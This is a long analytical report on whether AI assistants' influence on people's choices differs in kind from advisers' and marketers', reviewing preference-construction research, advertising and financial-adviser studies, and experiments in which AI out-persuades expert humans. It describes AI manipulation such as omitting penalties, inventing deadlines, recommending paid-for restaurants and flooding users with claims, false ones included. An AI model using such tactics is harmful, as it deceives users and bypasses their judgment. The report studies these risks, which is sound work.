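# Does AI influence on people's choices differ in kind from that of advisers and marketers?

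## The argument that people's choices have always been shaped by others

Parents, doctors, salespeople and advertisers have always shaped people's choices through what they offer, recommend, say or leave out. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now do this too, and people disagree about whether their influence differs in kind.

A person with no view on savings plans might ask an AI assistant which of two to choose. Plan A pays a fixed rate but locks the money up for five years. Plan B pays a rate that can fall, but the saver can withdraw at any time. The assistant recommends Plan A with a brief explanation, and the person takes it. A bank clerk or a brother-in-law could have given the same answer with the same result, so on one view the assistant's influence is the same in kind as theirs. On the other view, the similarity holds only for this one conversation. It no longer holds when we consider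 how many such conversations there are, what the assistant knows about each saver, and how its answers came to be worded as they are.

### Preferences that form during the choice

In the everyday picture of choosing, people look inside themselves, find out what they want and pick the option that fits. The preface to *The Construction of Preference* (2006), a collection edited by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, describes this as an internal menu that people consult, whether they are buying ice cream or electing a politician. A preference that is on the menu before anyone presents the options is a prior preference. The saver has no prior preference between plans A and B. They may want a comfortable old age, but that wish doesn't favor either plan.

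Slovic's article *The Construction of Preference*, which predates the book of the same title, quotes a story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks many preferences work most like the last umpire's calls. People often form a constructed preference, which is one they build while answering a question, partly from how it is asked.

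His main argument rests on pairs of bets that he and Lichtenstein designed. In one pair, the safe bet gives 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gives 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both have an average gain of 9 chips. A person may choose the safe bet but, when asked the lowest price they would sell each bet for, give a higher price for the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. If a selling price is the sum a person finds exactly as good as the bet, these answers are circular. The person prefers the safe bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as its price, prefers that price to the safe bet's lower price, and finds that lower price as good as the safe bet.

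So either the person's preferences are circular, or the way of asking changed the answer. Slovic attributes most reversals to the way of asking. Someone pricing a bet starts from the largest possible win and adjusts downward imprecisely, while someone choosing between bets focuses more on the odds. It is hard to see grounds for calling one answer the true preference and the other a mistake.

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, apply the idea to shopping. They argue that because people can process only so much information, they often come to a choice without well-defined preferences and construct them using whatever strategy suits the task. Our saver could compare rates, fees, the lock-up or the soundness of the provider, and whoever describes the plans largely determines which of these the saver compares. The options listed also affect the choice.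 The 2006 preface describes shoppers who might prefer a small television to a medium-sized one until a large one is added to the display, when many would switch to the medium. An assistant could similarly make five years look moderate by also mentioning a ten-year Plan C.

Few researchers think that people form their preferences from nothing each time they choose. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position, which they say most in the field hold, that preferences become stable with experience. A first-time parent shopping for a stroller notices that some are heavy and some light, but does not know whether weight is good (stable) or bad (awkward). A parent who has pushed a heavy one for two years knows what to avoid. An adviser therefore has the most room to influence a choice when the person has little experience of it, as with a first pension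 or an unfamiliar illness more than a weekly grocery order.

The effect can also outlast the choice. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that people's preferences often follow from their behaviour. Someone who holds Plan A for five years may come to think of themselves as a fixed-rate sort of person and bring that preference to the next decision. For this reason, Franklin and colleagues object to a common defence of nudging (steering people by arranging their options), that it influences only behaviour and leaves everyone free to choose. If behaviour shapes preferences, the arrangement has also changed what the person will want next time.

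### Persuasion, manipulation and influence that nobody intends

Shaping someone's preferences can help them or deceive them. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by large language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence as any change that one party brings about in another's beliefs or behaviour. They define persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which works openly through reason and evidence, and manipulation, which works covertly by exploiting weak points in how people decide. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs.

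Other writers use "persuasion" only for the open kind that gives reasons, and this narrower use is more useful for comparing a clerk with an AI assistant. Persuasion gives a person reasons or information they can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives the person or bypasses their judgment. Under the test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the line at awareness, defining manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding.

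The assistant might recommend Plan A because it pays half a percentage point more and the saver has said they will not need the money soon. The saver can check both claims, so this is persuasion. If the assistant falsely adds that the offer closes tonight, this is manipulation. An answer that is true in every sentence but leaves out the penalty for early withdrawal is harder to classify. Jones and Bergen use this kind of selective telling as their example of a place where there may be no bright line between persuasion and manipulation. Emotional appeals are also hard to classify. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation to include playing on emotional vulnerabilities to get past a person's deliberation, but a brother-in-law who speaks with feeling about the year he could not reach his savings is also giving a reason.

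Some influence on choices is unplanned. The assistant may name Plan A only because its training text described fixed rates more favourably. Definitions of manipulation and persuasion usually depend on the influencer's intentions, and it is unclear how to apply them to software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) divides manipulation into four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it has intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a deliberately weak sense of intent, which requires only that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective.

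*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a Cardiff University post in a series on online manipulation, allows for influence that is neither intended nor accidental. YouTube's developers built its recommender to maximise engagement, and that function explains why people stay on the site, even though the recommender itself has no intentions.

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, drop the requirement of intent and count as influence any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 became convinced that LaMDA, a conversational model he was checking for discriminatory language, was sentient. Google did not intend the model to convince him of that. Jones and Bergen see a drawback in definitions this broad, which group random errors with falsehoods that vary with what training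 has rewarded, even though the two carry different risks. Both still count as choice-shaping, and either could be at work in the savings example.

### The optimist's argument

With those terms in place, the case that AI assistants bring nothing new has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Other people routinely shape what a person prefers, often by helping to form a preference where there was none.
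2. Societies accept this.
3. An AI assistant that recommends a savings plan does the same thing as a person who recommends one.
4. So AI assistants raise no new problem.

Premise 1 follows almost directly from the work on constructed preferences, though how much advisers and advertisers influence people is a separate question. Premise 2 is also well supported. Politicians court voters, firms court customers and friends argue over which film to see, and *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age* (Schneier on Security) describes such persuasion as essential for large groups to work together. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, points to the resources that go into state-sponsored schooling and public-awareness campaigns, which exist partly to change what people want.

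Jones and Bergen set out a related argument that language models might add very little to persuasion, because whole industries have spent decades refining it. Models might be unable to improve on the best human messages, or the messages on opposing sides might cancel out. Measurements could overturn this prediction about the size of AI influence. The numbered argument is that the influence is the same in kind, so finding that assistants are rather good at persuading would not refute it.

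A fair comparison must also consider what the assistant replaces. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) argues that the consequences of AI persuasion depend on how it compares with the advocacy it displaces, much of which is already selective or misleading. The saver, for example, might otherwise take advice from a clerk who has a monthly sales target.

The argument's weak points are in premises 2 and 3. Societies accept ordinary influence under certain conditions. People can usually see what a salesman wants, others contradict him, different advisers make different mistakes, pressing anyone takes time and money, and someone is held responsible for bad advice. Premise 2 is true of influence under these conditions, but it does not follow that people accept influence without them. Premise 3 is true of the single conversation about Plan A. To reach the conclusion, the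 optimist also has to assume that what is harmless in one conversation stays harmless when one company's product has the same conversation with millions of people.

### Four claimed differences

Proponents of the rejoinder dispute that assumption. Burtell and Woodside gave an early version of it in March 2023, when they wrote that AI could "qualitatively alter our relationship to and views regarding persuasion". They do not claim that persuasion itself becomes a different thing, and they start from the point that it is far older than AI. Most later versions of the rejoinder draw on four differences that appear in scattered places in their paper.

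Most versions start with scale. Political campaigns pay for advertisements and recruit volunteers to knock on doors, with uncertain results. Burtell and Woodside expect that AI systems with personal ties to their users, if allowed to carry political advertising, would do this work at lower cost and with almost no people. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* also identifies personalized interaction time as the bottleneck, and guesses that friends and partners change people's views far more than any campaign does. On this account, AI persuasion could be dangerous without brilliant arguments. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* likewise argues that the main risk comes from scale, speed and coordination rather than from how persuasive any single message is.

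Another claimed difference is personalization, which means fitting a message or recommendation to what is known about one individual. A celebrity cannot film a separate advertisement for every customer, but a chatbot companion talks with each user individually. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user who asks their companion what to have for dinner, and it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention.

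They also worry about correlated influence, in which one source, or several similar ones, pushes many people the same way. They write that if machines came to hold most of a society's persuasive power, human beliefs might become highly correlated with those of the machines, and so depend on the few people who run them.

The remaining difference is optimizing presentation, which means choosing wording, order and emphasis by measuring which version best produces a target outcome. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. Burtell and Woodside compare this to having a team of speechwriters and picking the speech that should work best on the audience.

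AI systems also have disadvantages compared with human persuaders. An AI system has no body language and no first-hand experience (it has never eaten at the restaurant it recommends). Many people distrust new technology, and it is uncertain whether people conform to a machine in private as they do to a group. Assistants that talk aloud have since removed part of the first disadvantage.

Later writers have been blunter. An article published by Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) states, "This isn't advertising", and describes it as especially troubling that each conversation is private and unaudited. Privacy alone does not justify that claim, since the brother-in-law's advice at the kitchen table is also private, although he does not advise several million people.

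### Three meanings of "in kind"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "in kind", which people use for at least three different claims.

A difference in kind can mean that AI influences people in a way no human adviser can. On this reading, the argument that people's choices have always been shaped by others is strong. Naming one savings plan, leaving out a penalty and adding a third option to change how the others look are all old techniques, and marketers were testing slogans against each other before language models existed. The best candidate for something new is a possibility raised by Jones and Bergen, that developers who reward a model directly for changing minds might end up with arguments that work in ways the model's own operators cannot understand. An assistant's ordinary answer about savings plans shows no sign of this.

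A difference in kind can also arise when the quantity of influence crosses a threshold, so that the usual limits stop working even though each single act is familiar. A campaign that needs only computing power doesn't have to decide whom to leave alone, as one that relies on door-to-door volunteers does. The optimist can therefore be right that nothing new happens in any one conversation and still be wrong about the effect on a whole town. But the threshold may never be reached. Jones and Bergen allow that if rival assistants argue for rival plans with equal skill, their efforts may cancel out.

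The last meaning is a change in which moral or legal rule applies. Burtell and Woodside give an example. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, does not evaluate "puffery", claims like "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount such talk from an advertiser. But they might take the same sentence at face value from a trusted personal assistant. This involves no new mechanism, since the words are familiar, and no threshold, since one conversation is enough, yet the rule that suits advertisers does not suit the assistant. Conversely, if a model found a new way to make people believe a false closing date, the mechanism would be new, but the ordinary rule against deceiving customers would still cover it.

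The three claims therefore need different evidence. To establish a new mechanism, researchers would have to show AI influencing people in a way that a skilled human adviser with the same information and time could not. Showing that a threshold has been crossed requires knowing how strong ordinary influence was beforehand. The claim that the rule has changed could hold even if assistants proved no more persuasive than bank clerks, because it depends on the moral question of what a saver is entitled to expect from whoever is answering.

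## How much advisers, salespeople, friends and advertising shape choices

People choose for many reasons at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one advertisement or adviser. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, reviewed research on targeted advertising and similar tools and found that researchers can rarely observe purchases. Many instead measure clicks, stated intentions to buy, or how long a person looks at an ad. A few large studies have measured what people bought, how they invested and whether they voted.

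### Television advertising

Sales figures tend to make advertising look more effective than it is, because firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy. A soup maker that advertises in winter will see sales rise along with its advertising even if the ads have no effect. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, therefore looked for changes in advertising unrelated to demand, and found them in how American firms buy airtime. Firms book as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, and what they can buy later depends on which slots are left in each city and at what price. A brand may therefore run more ads in one city than in another for reasons unrelated to local demand.

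The three economists matched television advertising to weekly sales in more than 12,000 American stores from 2010 to 2014, for 288 established brands of packaged goods. For each brand they estimated an equation of this form:

log Q = β log(1 + A) + α log p + controls

Q is the quantity a store sells in a week and p stands for prices. A is the "advertising stock", the sum of advertising this week and in the previous 52 weeks, with each week counting 90% as much as the week after it. The controls remove the effects of seasons, general trends and lasting differences between stores. β is roughly the percentage by which sales rise, now and later, when advertising goes up by 1%.

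For the median brand, β was 0.014, meaning that 1% more advertising would raise sales by about 0.014%, and doubling advertising would raise them by about 1%. The mean β was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the controls the median was 0.030, so about half of the apparent effect came from firms advertising to people who were going to buy anyway. In the same equations, a 1% price cut went with about a 1.6% rise in sales for the median brand, roughly a hundred times the response to 1% more advertising.

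These effects are usually too small to pay for the ads. Assuming manufacturers earn 30 cents on every dollar shoppers spend, the median brand lost 88% of what it spent on advertising in an average week. More than 80% of brands would have made more money by dropping a typical week's ads, and only about a third made more money with their full advertising schedule than they would have with no ads.

Other researchers have found larger effects. In 1995, Lodish and colleagues summarized experiments that randomly varied which ads households saw. On average, a 1% increase in advertising raised sales of established products by 0.05%. Reviews of published studies put the average above 0.15%, though journals may favor studies that find an effect. Even at 0.15%, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only about 11%.

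Shapiro and colleagues warn that their results need not apply to new products. Someone who has bought the same soft drink for years already knows whether they like it, and Hoeffler and Ariely argued that experience makes preferences more stable. Television advertising for familiar brands is therefore probably close to the weakest form of influence on choice. A small effect per person can also add up across a large audience. Susser and Grimaldi describe an experiment in which ads matched to people's psychological traits led to a purchase less than 1% of the time but reached more than 3.5 million people. If half of one percent of that audience had bought something, that would be about 17,500 purchases.

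### Financial advisers

An adviser talks to far fewer people and has much more effect on each. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used records of more than 10,000 Canadian financial advisers and their 800,000 clients to study why some clients held more of their savings in shares than others. Textbook finance explains such differences by traits of the client, such as age, income and willingness to take risks.

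The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolio in stocks on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. But all the recorded client traits together explained only 12% of the variation in the proportion they held in stocks. Adding the identity of the adviser raised the figure to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed that proportion by 20 percentage points, or $10,000 for a client with $50,000 saved.

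Cautious people may simply choose cautious advisers, so Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and toward what the new adviser's clients held. The clients' appetite for risk presumably did not change when their adviser left, so this is good evidence that advisers were shaping the portfolios. The records also showed what many advisers held in their own accounts, and in the 2014 working-paper version, Foerster and colleagues found this to be by far the strongest predictor of what their clients held. An adviser who liked shares tended to have clients with a lot of shares, whoever the clients were.

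The working paper also estimated the effect of having an adviser at all. In 2001 Canada began to require firms that sell mutual funds, and their advisers, to register and meet new standards everywhere except Quebec. The number of advisers appears to have fallen, and the share of households using one dropped by about four percentage points relative to Quebec, from a base of 43%. By comparing how households invested in Quebec and in the rest of Canada, the researchers estimated that having an adviser raised the share of a household's portfolio in equities by 30 percentage points and its chance of owning any equities by 59 points. This estimate is less secure than the comparison between advisers because it relies on a small drop in adviser use and applies only to households that the rule affected. If it is roughly right, advisers largely determined whether those households invested in the stock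 market.

If shares earn six percentage points a year more than safe assets, holding 30 points more of a portfolio in shares adds 1.8 points a year to its return. But the clients paid 1.7 points a year more in fees than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund, which adjusts the mix by age without an adviser, so the extra fees took nearly all of the gain.

Many of these clients were the kind of people who form their preferences as they choose. About 43% described their financial knowledge as low and only 6% as high. Still, advisers and client traits together explained just 30% of the variation, so an adviser's influence has limits even with clients like these.

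### Friends

The influence of friends is harder to study, because friends resemble each other even before they influence one another. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, got around this with a randomized experiment on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Around 600,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw no reminder.

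The researchers then checked some of these users against public voting records. The reminder without pictures made no measurable difference. The one with friends' faces raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that it produced some 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 as the effect spread to those users' friends.

The experiment shows that the same message can work when it appears with friends' photographs and fail without them. A row of small photographs is very limited social contact, and a brother-in-law who explains at dinner why he moved his savings may have much more effect.

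Sales, portfolios and turnout are different outcomes, so these figures cannot go on a single scale, but the effects range widely. Most brands' advertising had an effect too small to detect, while a change of adviser could move a fifth of someone's savings. The adviser had several advantages over the advertiser: the client had asked for help, knew little about the subject, and often stayed for years. These studies do not separate the effects of those advantages, so they do not show which matters most.

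### Whether producers create the wants they satisfy

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that production in a rich country creates many of the wants it goes on to satisfy. He thought this happened passively, when one person buys a car and the neighbors start wanting one, and actively, when firms advertise. He therefore rejected the idea that a rich country should keep producing more because people want more: "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants."

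Galbraith thought that persuasion works only on people who do not already know what they want. A hungry man, for example, doesn't need an advertising agency to tell him about food. This is close to what psychologists later said about constructed preferences.

His evidence that advertising creates wants was largely the amount firms spend on it. A later edition of the book puts American advertising at about $110 billion in 1987. The television study weakens this inference, since it found that most brands spent heavily on unprofitable ads. It weakens his argument less for new products, because the study did not cover them and he thought firms had to launch them with a suitable campaign.

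Friedrich Hayek, an economist who disagreed with Galbraith on most questions about free markets, replied three years later in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. But he argued that learned wants can still be important. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, so if learned wants were worthless, all of literature would be worthless too.

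This part of the reply is convincing, and it applies beyond advertising. Showing that someone else shaped a preference doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. A saver who learned from an aunt to value security has as good a claim to that preference as anyone has to theirs.

Hayek's other objection to Galbraith was that producers affect what people want, but no single producer determines it, because each one's success depends on what the others do and on many other influences. He described their efforts as "joint but uncoordinated". He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer really could decide what consumers wanted. His defense of ordinary influence therefore depends on how markets happen to be arranged, with many rivals trying to influence people.

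He also thought that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of other consumers would soon offset it. The Facebook experiment offers some evidence that example is powerful. But other people's example offsets a producer's pressure only if they have not been under the same pressure themselves. If one producer has persuaded all the neighbors, their example will reinforce its message. The experiment also shows that a company can use friends' example for its own purposes, since Facebook decided who would see their friends' faces.

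The adviser study shows a different gap in Hayek's argument. Canada has thousands of competing advisers, so no one controls how Canadians as a whole invest, but each client deals mostly with one adviser. Hayek's argument can therefore be right about the country's wants as a whole even if competition does little to protect each client from their own adviser's influence.

### How well people resist

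People may also be hard to fool, which would be a reason for calm with or without competition. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier reviews evidence from psychology and social science and argues that a reasonably well-adapted species should not be strongly gullible. He calls people's defenses epistemic vigilance. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, judge the arguments, and trust a source more when it seems competent and well-meaning. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier goes further and claims that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from religious leaders, politicians or advertisers.

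The television results fit this view well, but other evidence fits it less well. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that others have greatly exaggerated how gullible the average person is, but finds his claim that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful far less persuasive. People who are generally careful can still be deceived by someone who makes enough effort.

Vigilance also depends on having something to check a message against. A shopper can compare an ad for soup with years of eating soup. The saver choosing between Plan A and Plan B has no such experience, so he has to judge the adviser instead of the advice. In the Canadian records, clients in this position paid a good deal in fees for portfolios that did not match their own traits very closely. They were not necessarily gullible, since it is sensible to trust someone who knows more, and an adviser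 who buys the same funds for himself is sincere and will come across that way.

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical reason why even a careful listener is at a disadvantage. He asks whether a speaker with a set of true facts can raise a listener's belief in a claim above a given level by telling only some of them. With 20 facts there are about a million possible selections, and with 40 there are about a trillion. The facts cannot be judged one at a time, because each new fact can change what the others imply. For example, a high interest rate makes a savings plan look attractive until the saver learns that the provider is in trouble, when the rate starts to look like a warning.

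Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Similarly, a persuasive selection of facts can be hard to find but easy to accept once someone else has found it. A listener can confirm that the facts presented favor Plan A, but would have to solve the hard problem alone to work out whether a different selection would have favored Plan B.

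The proof concerns the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy. But the proof still helps explain why law, advertising and politics have needed so many skilled people.

### Five limits on ordinary influence

Societies accept ordinary influence under conditions that this report groups into five limits: the motives behind it are visible, people hear rival voices, advisers' errors are independent of one another, time and money are scarce, and someone is answerable. Another writer might divide these conditions differently. Each limit already fails in some cases that involve only humans.

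Mercier says people adjust their trust to what a speaker wants, but they can do this only if they can tell what the speaker wants. Viewers know that a soup commercial is meant to sell soup, so they discount it. Publishers hide this motive with native advertising, which they design to blend in with the articles around it. Clients may also miss the motive of an adviser whose income comes from the funds he recommends.

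Hayek's defense depends on people hearing from competing sources. The maker of Diet Pepsi advertises against Diet Coke, and a shopper can also ask a friend. Hayek himself mentions schools as an exception, since they try to give children a taste for literature. A pupil usually has one literature teacher at a time and cannot choose another. Most people approve of this teaching, so influence can be acceptable without competing sources, but the pupil then has to rely on the teacher's good judgment.

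If one financial adviser is too cautious and another too bold, their mistakes partly cancel out across a town, even though each client hears from only one of them. This stops when advisers all learn the same bad habit. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar found in a field experiment, cited by Foerster and colleagues, that advisers encouraged clients to chase past returns and buy actively managed funds. Where that habit is common, clients of different advisers will make the same mistake at the same time.

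Persuasion also takes time and money, so persuaders have to choose whom to try to persuade. Half of the advisers in the Canadian working paper's main sample had 24 clients or fewer. But money limits influence less than one might expect. The median brand in the television study spent $10.5 million a year on TV ads, and most brands kept buying ads well past the point where the ads paid for themselves. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may fear losing their jobs if anyone shows that their campaigns lose money.

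Where the other limits are weak, accountability for bad advice may still protect people. This matters most with advisers, because their clients often cannot judge the advice themselves. The Canadian rules of 2001 required advisers to be trained and to deal with clients fairly, honestly and in good faith, but did not create a fiduciary duty to put clients' interests first. An adviser could sincerely recommend the expensive funds that he owned himself, and not be answerable when the fees took most of his clients' gains. A friend who passes on a bad tip is even less accountable.

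## Scale: what cheap and unlimited conversation adds

The claim that AI influence differs because of its scale can mean that it reaches more people, that each conversation costs less, or that each conversation carries more information. These do not always go together. A television advertisement reaches millions of viewers without conversing with them, while half of the Canadian advisers had 24 clients or fewer and often kept them for years. An AI assistant could hold a long conversation with each of several million people. How much influence that adds depends on how persuasive the conversations are and how hard it is to get people to have them.

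### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a team from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders in four experiments. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The team preregistered the design and main analysis of each before collecting any data.

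In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. Software matched participants at random with a person or a model such as Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.4, and nobody told them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much further participants moved toward the stance than the comparison group did.

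The human persuaders were well prepared. Besides 132 random members of the public, the team recruited 87 top finishers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 competitive debaters, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which stances to argue and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

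| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The team estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best was about 4 points below the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

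The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children asked participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. They raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. People may be harder to persuade about larger decisions, such as those about a pension.

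Most of the effect on opinions was gone within a year. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants re-rated their opinions. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The team could no longer detect any effect on a new donation. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but its results fit the view that a single conversation rarely changes anyone's mind for long.

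### Where the lead comes from

The team tried to close the gap from both sides. They first coached 43 of the debaters, who spent two four-hour sessions practicing against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only an estimated 1.0 point, which may be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters were 6.0 points behind before coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

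The team then limited the AI's speed and length to roughly match the debaters'. The AI had been replying with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to send 54. Now it waited about as long as a debater and wrote 55 words on average. Because models follow length instructions only loosely, the team reset the target every day to pull the running average toward the debaters' 51 words. For example, a model that had averaged 60 words over the first half of the data would have a target of 42 for the second half. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

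The team's explanation is that the AI normally makes more factual claims in a conversation. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

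The number of claims probably doesn't fully explain how persuasive a conversation is. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. They seem to have persuaded more with each claim, or to have done something else that the count misses. The slowed AI also took longer to reply, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shorter messages from that of slower ones.

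Still, this comparison comes close to testing for a new mechanism. Given about as much time and as many words as the coached debaters, the AI did no better. Its lead over experts therefore looks like a difference of degree that comes from how fast it can write. But even the slowed AI has about twice the effect of a random member of the public, so a saver who asks an assistant instead of a brother-in-law may be talking to a much better advocate.

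A high rate of claims could also make persuasion harder to resist without any new mechanism. A leaflet can hold 37 claims too, but it can't answer an objection. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a reader meets a new one about every 23 seconds while also typing replies. Persuasion in the strict sense requires people to inspect the reasons they are given, and few could do so at that pace. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

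The study does not establish why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. Readers might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. If that is the main explanation, the AI persuades people largely by quantity, and its reasons matter less than they seem to.

### What the design leaves out

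The experiments used only text, which gives AI its largest advantage in speed. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and a debater can say far more in a minute and a half than they can type. A spoken contest should therefore be closer, though the team did not run one. People might also gain from being seen and heard, but the team cites recent studies that found only a small benefit from video over text in political messages. The chat software also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a campaign's staff could do.

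All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Much real advice comes from someone the person already knows, and the team acknowledges that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to a trusted friend or doctor. The Facebook voting experiment is consistent with this, since its reminder to vote worked only when it appeared with friends' faces.

The researchers also paid the people being persuaded for their attention, at about £12 an hour, the same rate they paid the random members of the public who tried to persuade them. A 14-minute conversation therefore cost about £2.80 for each side. Replacing the persuader with software removes only the persuader's wage.

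### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated what it would cost a political campaign to pay for both. They first compared chatbots with videos in two experiments on roughly 10,000 people. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be a human or an AI. In the other, a newer chatbot did no better than real 30- to 60-second campaign ads on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

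These chatbots did not outperform human persuasion, perhaps partly because they wrote so little. In the second experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 281 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the AI in the 2026 experiments wrote in a single message. Chen and colleagues also used older models and told the chatbot to listen, build rapport and use simple language, while the later team told theirs to provide information.

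Other early studies found similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders and found almost no difference overall (0.02 of a standard deviation), though results varied widely between studies. Seven of its twelve comparisons were between single written messages, so in those the AI could not benefit from replying faster.

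Chen and colleagues measured the cost of starting a conversation by buying ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including about 5 cents for running the model. They assumed that a conversation would persuade 5 people in every 100 in the long run, as in the first experiment, so each persuaded voter cost $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, lowered it to $48.

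For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with unskippable video ads costs $100. Political practitioners told them that such ads cost $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. Chen and colleagues assumed that a real ad has only 1% of the effect it had in the experiment, or 0.05 percentage points, because people watch less carefully at home than in a paid experiment. The cost per persuaded voter is therefore $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

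The comparison depends heavily on that 1%. It was the lowest guess among 12 experts Chen and colleagues surveyed, and the median was 14%. At 14%, a persuaded voter would cost about $7 through ads, and chatbots would be several times more expensive. Chen and colleagues also assumed that chatbots work as well on the public as on paid participants, which they acknowledge may be too generous. It is therefore unclear from these estimates whether AI persuasion is cheaper than a campaign's usual methods.

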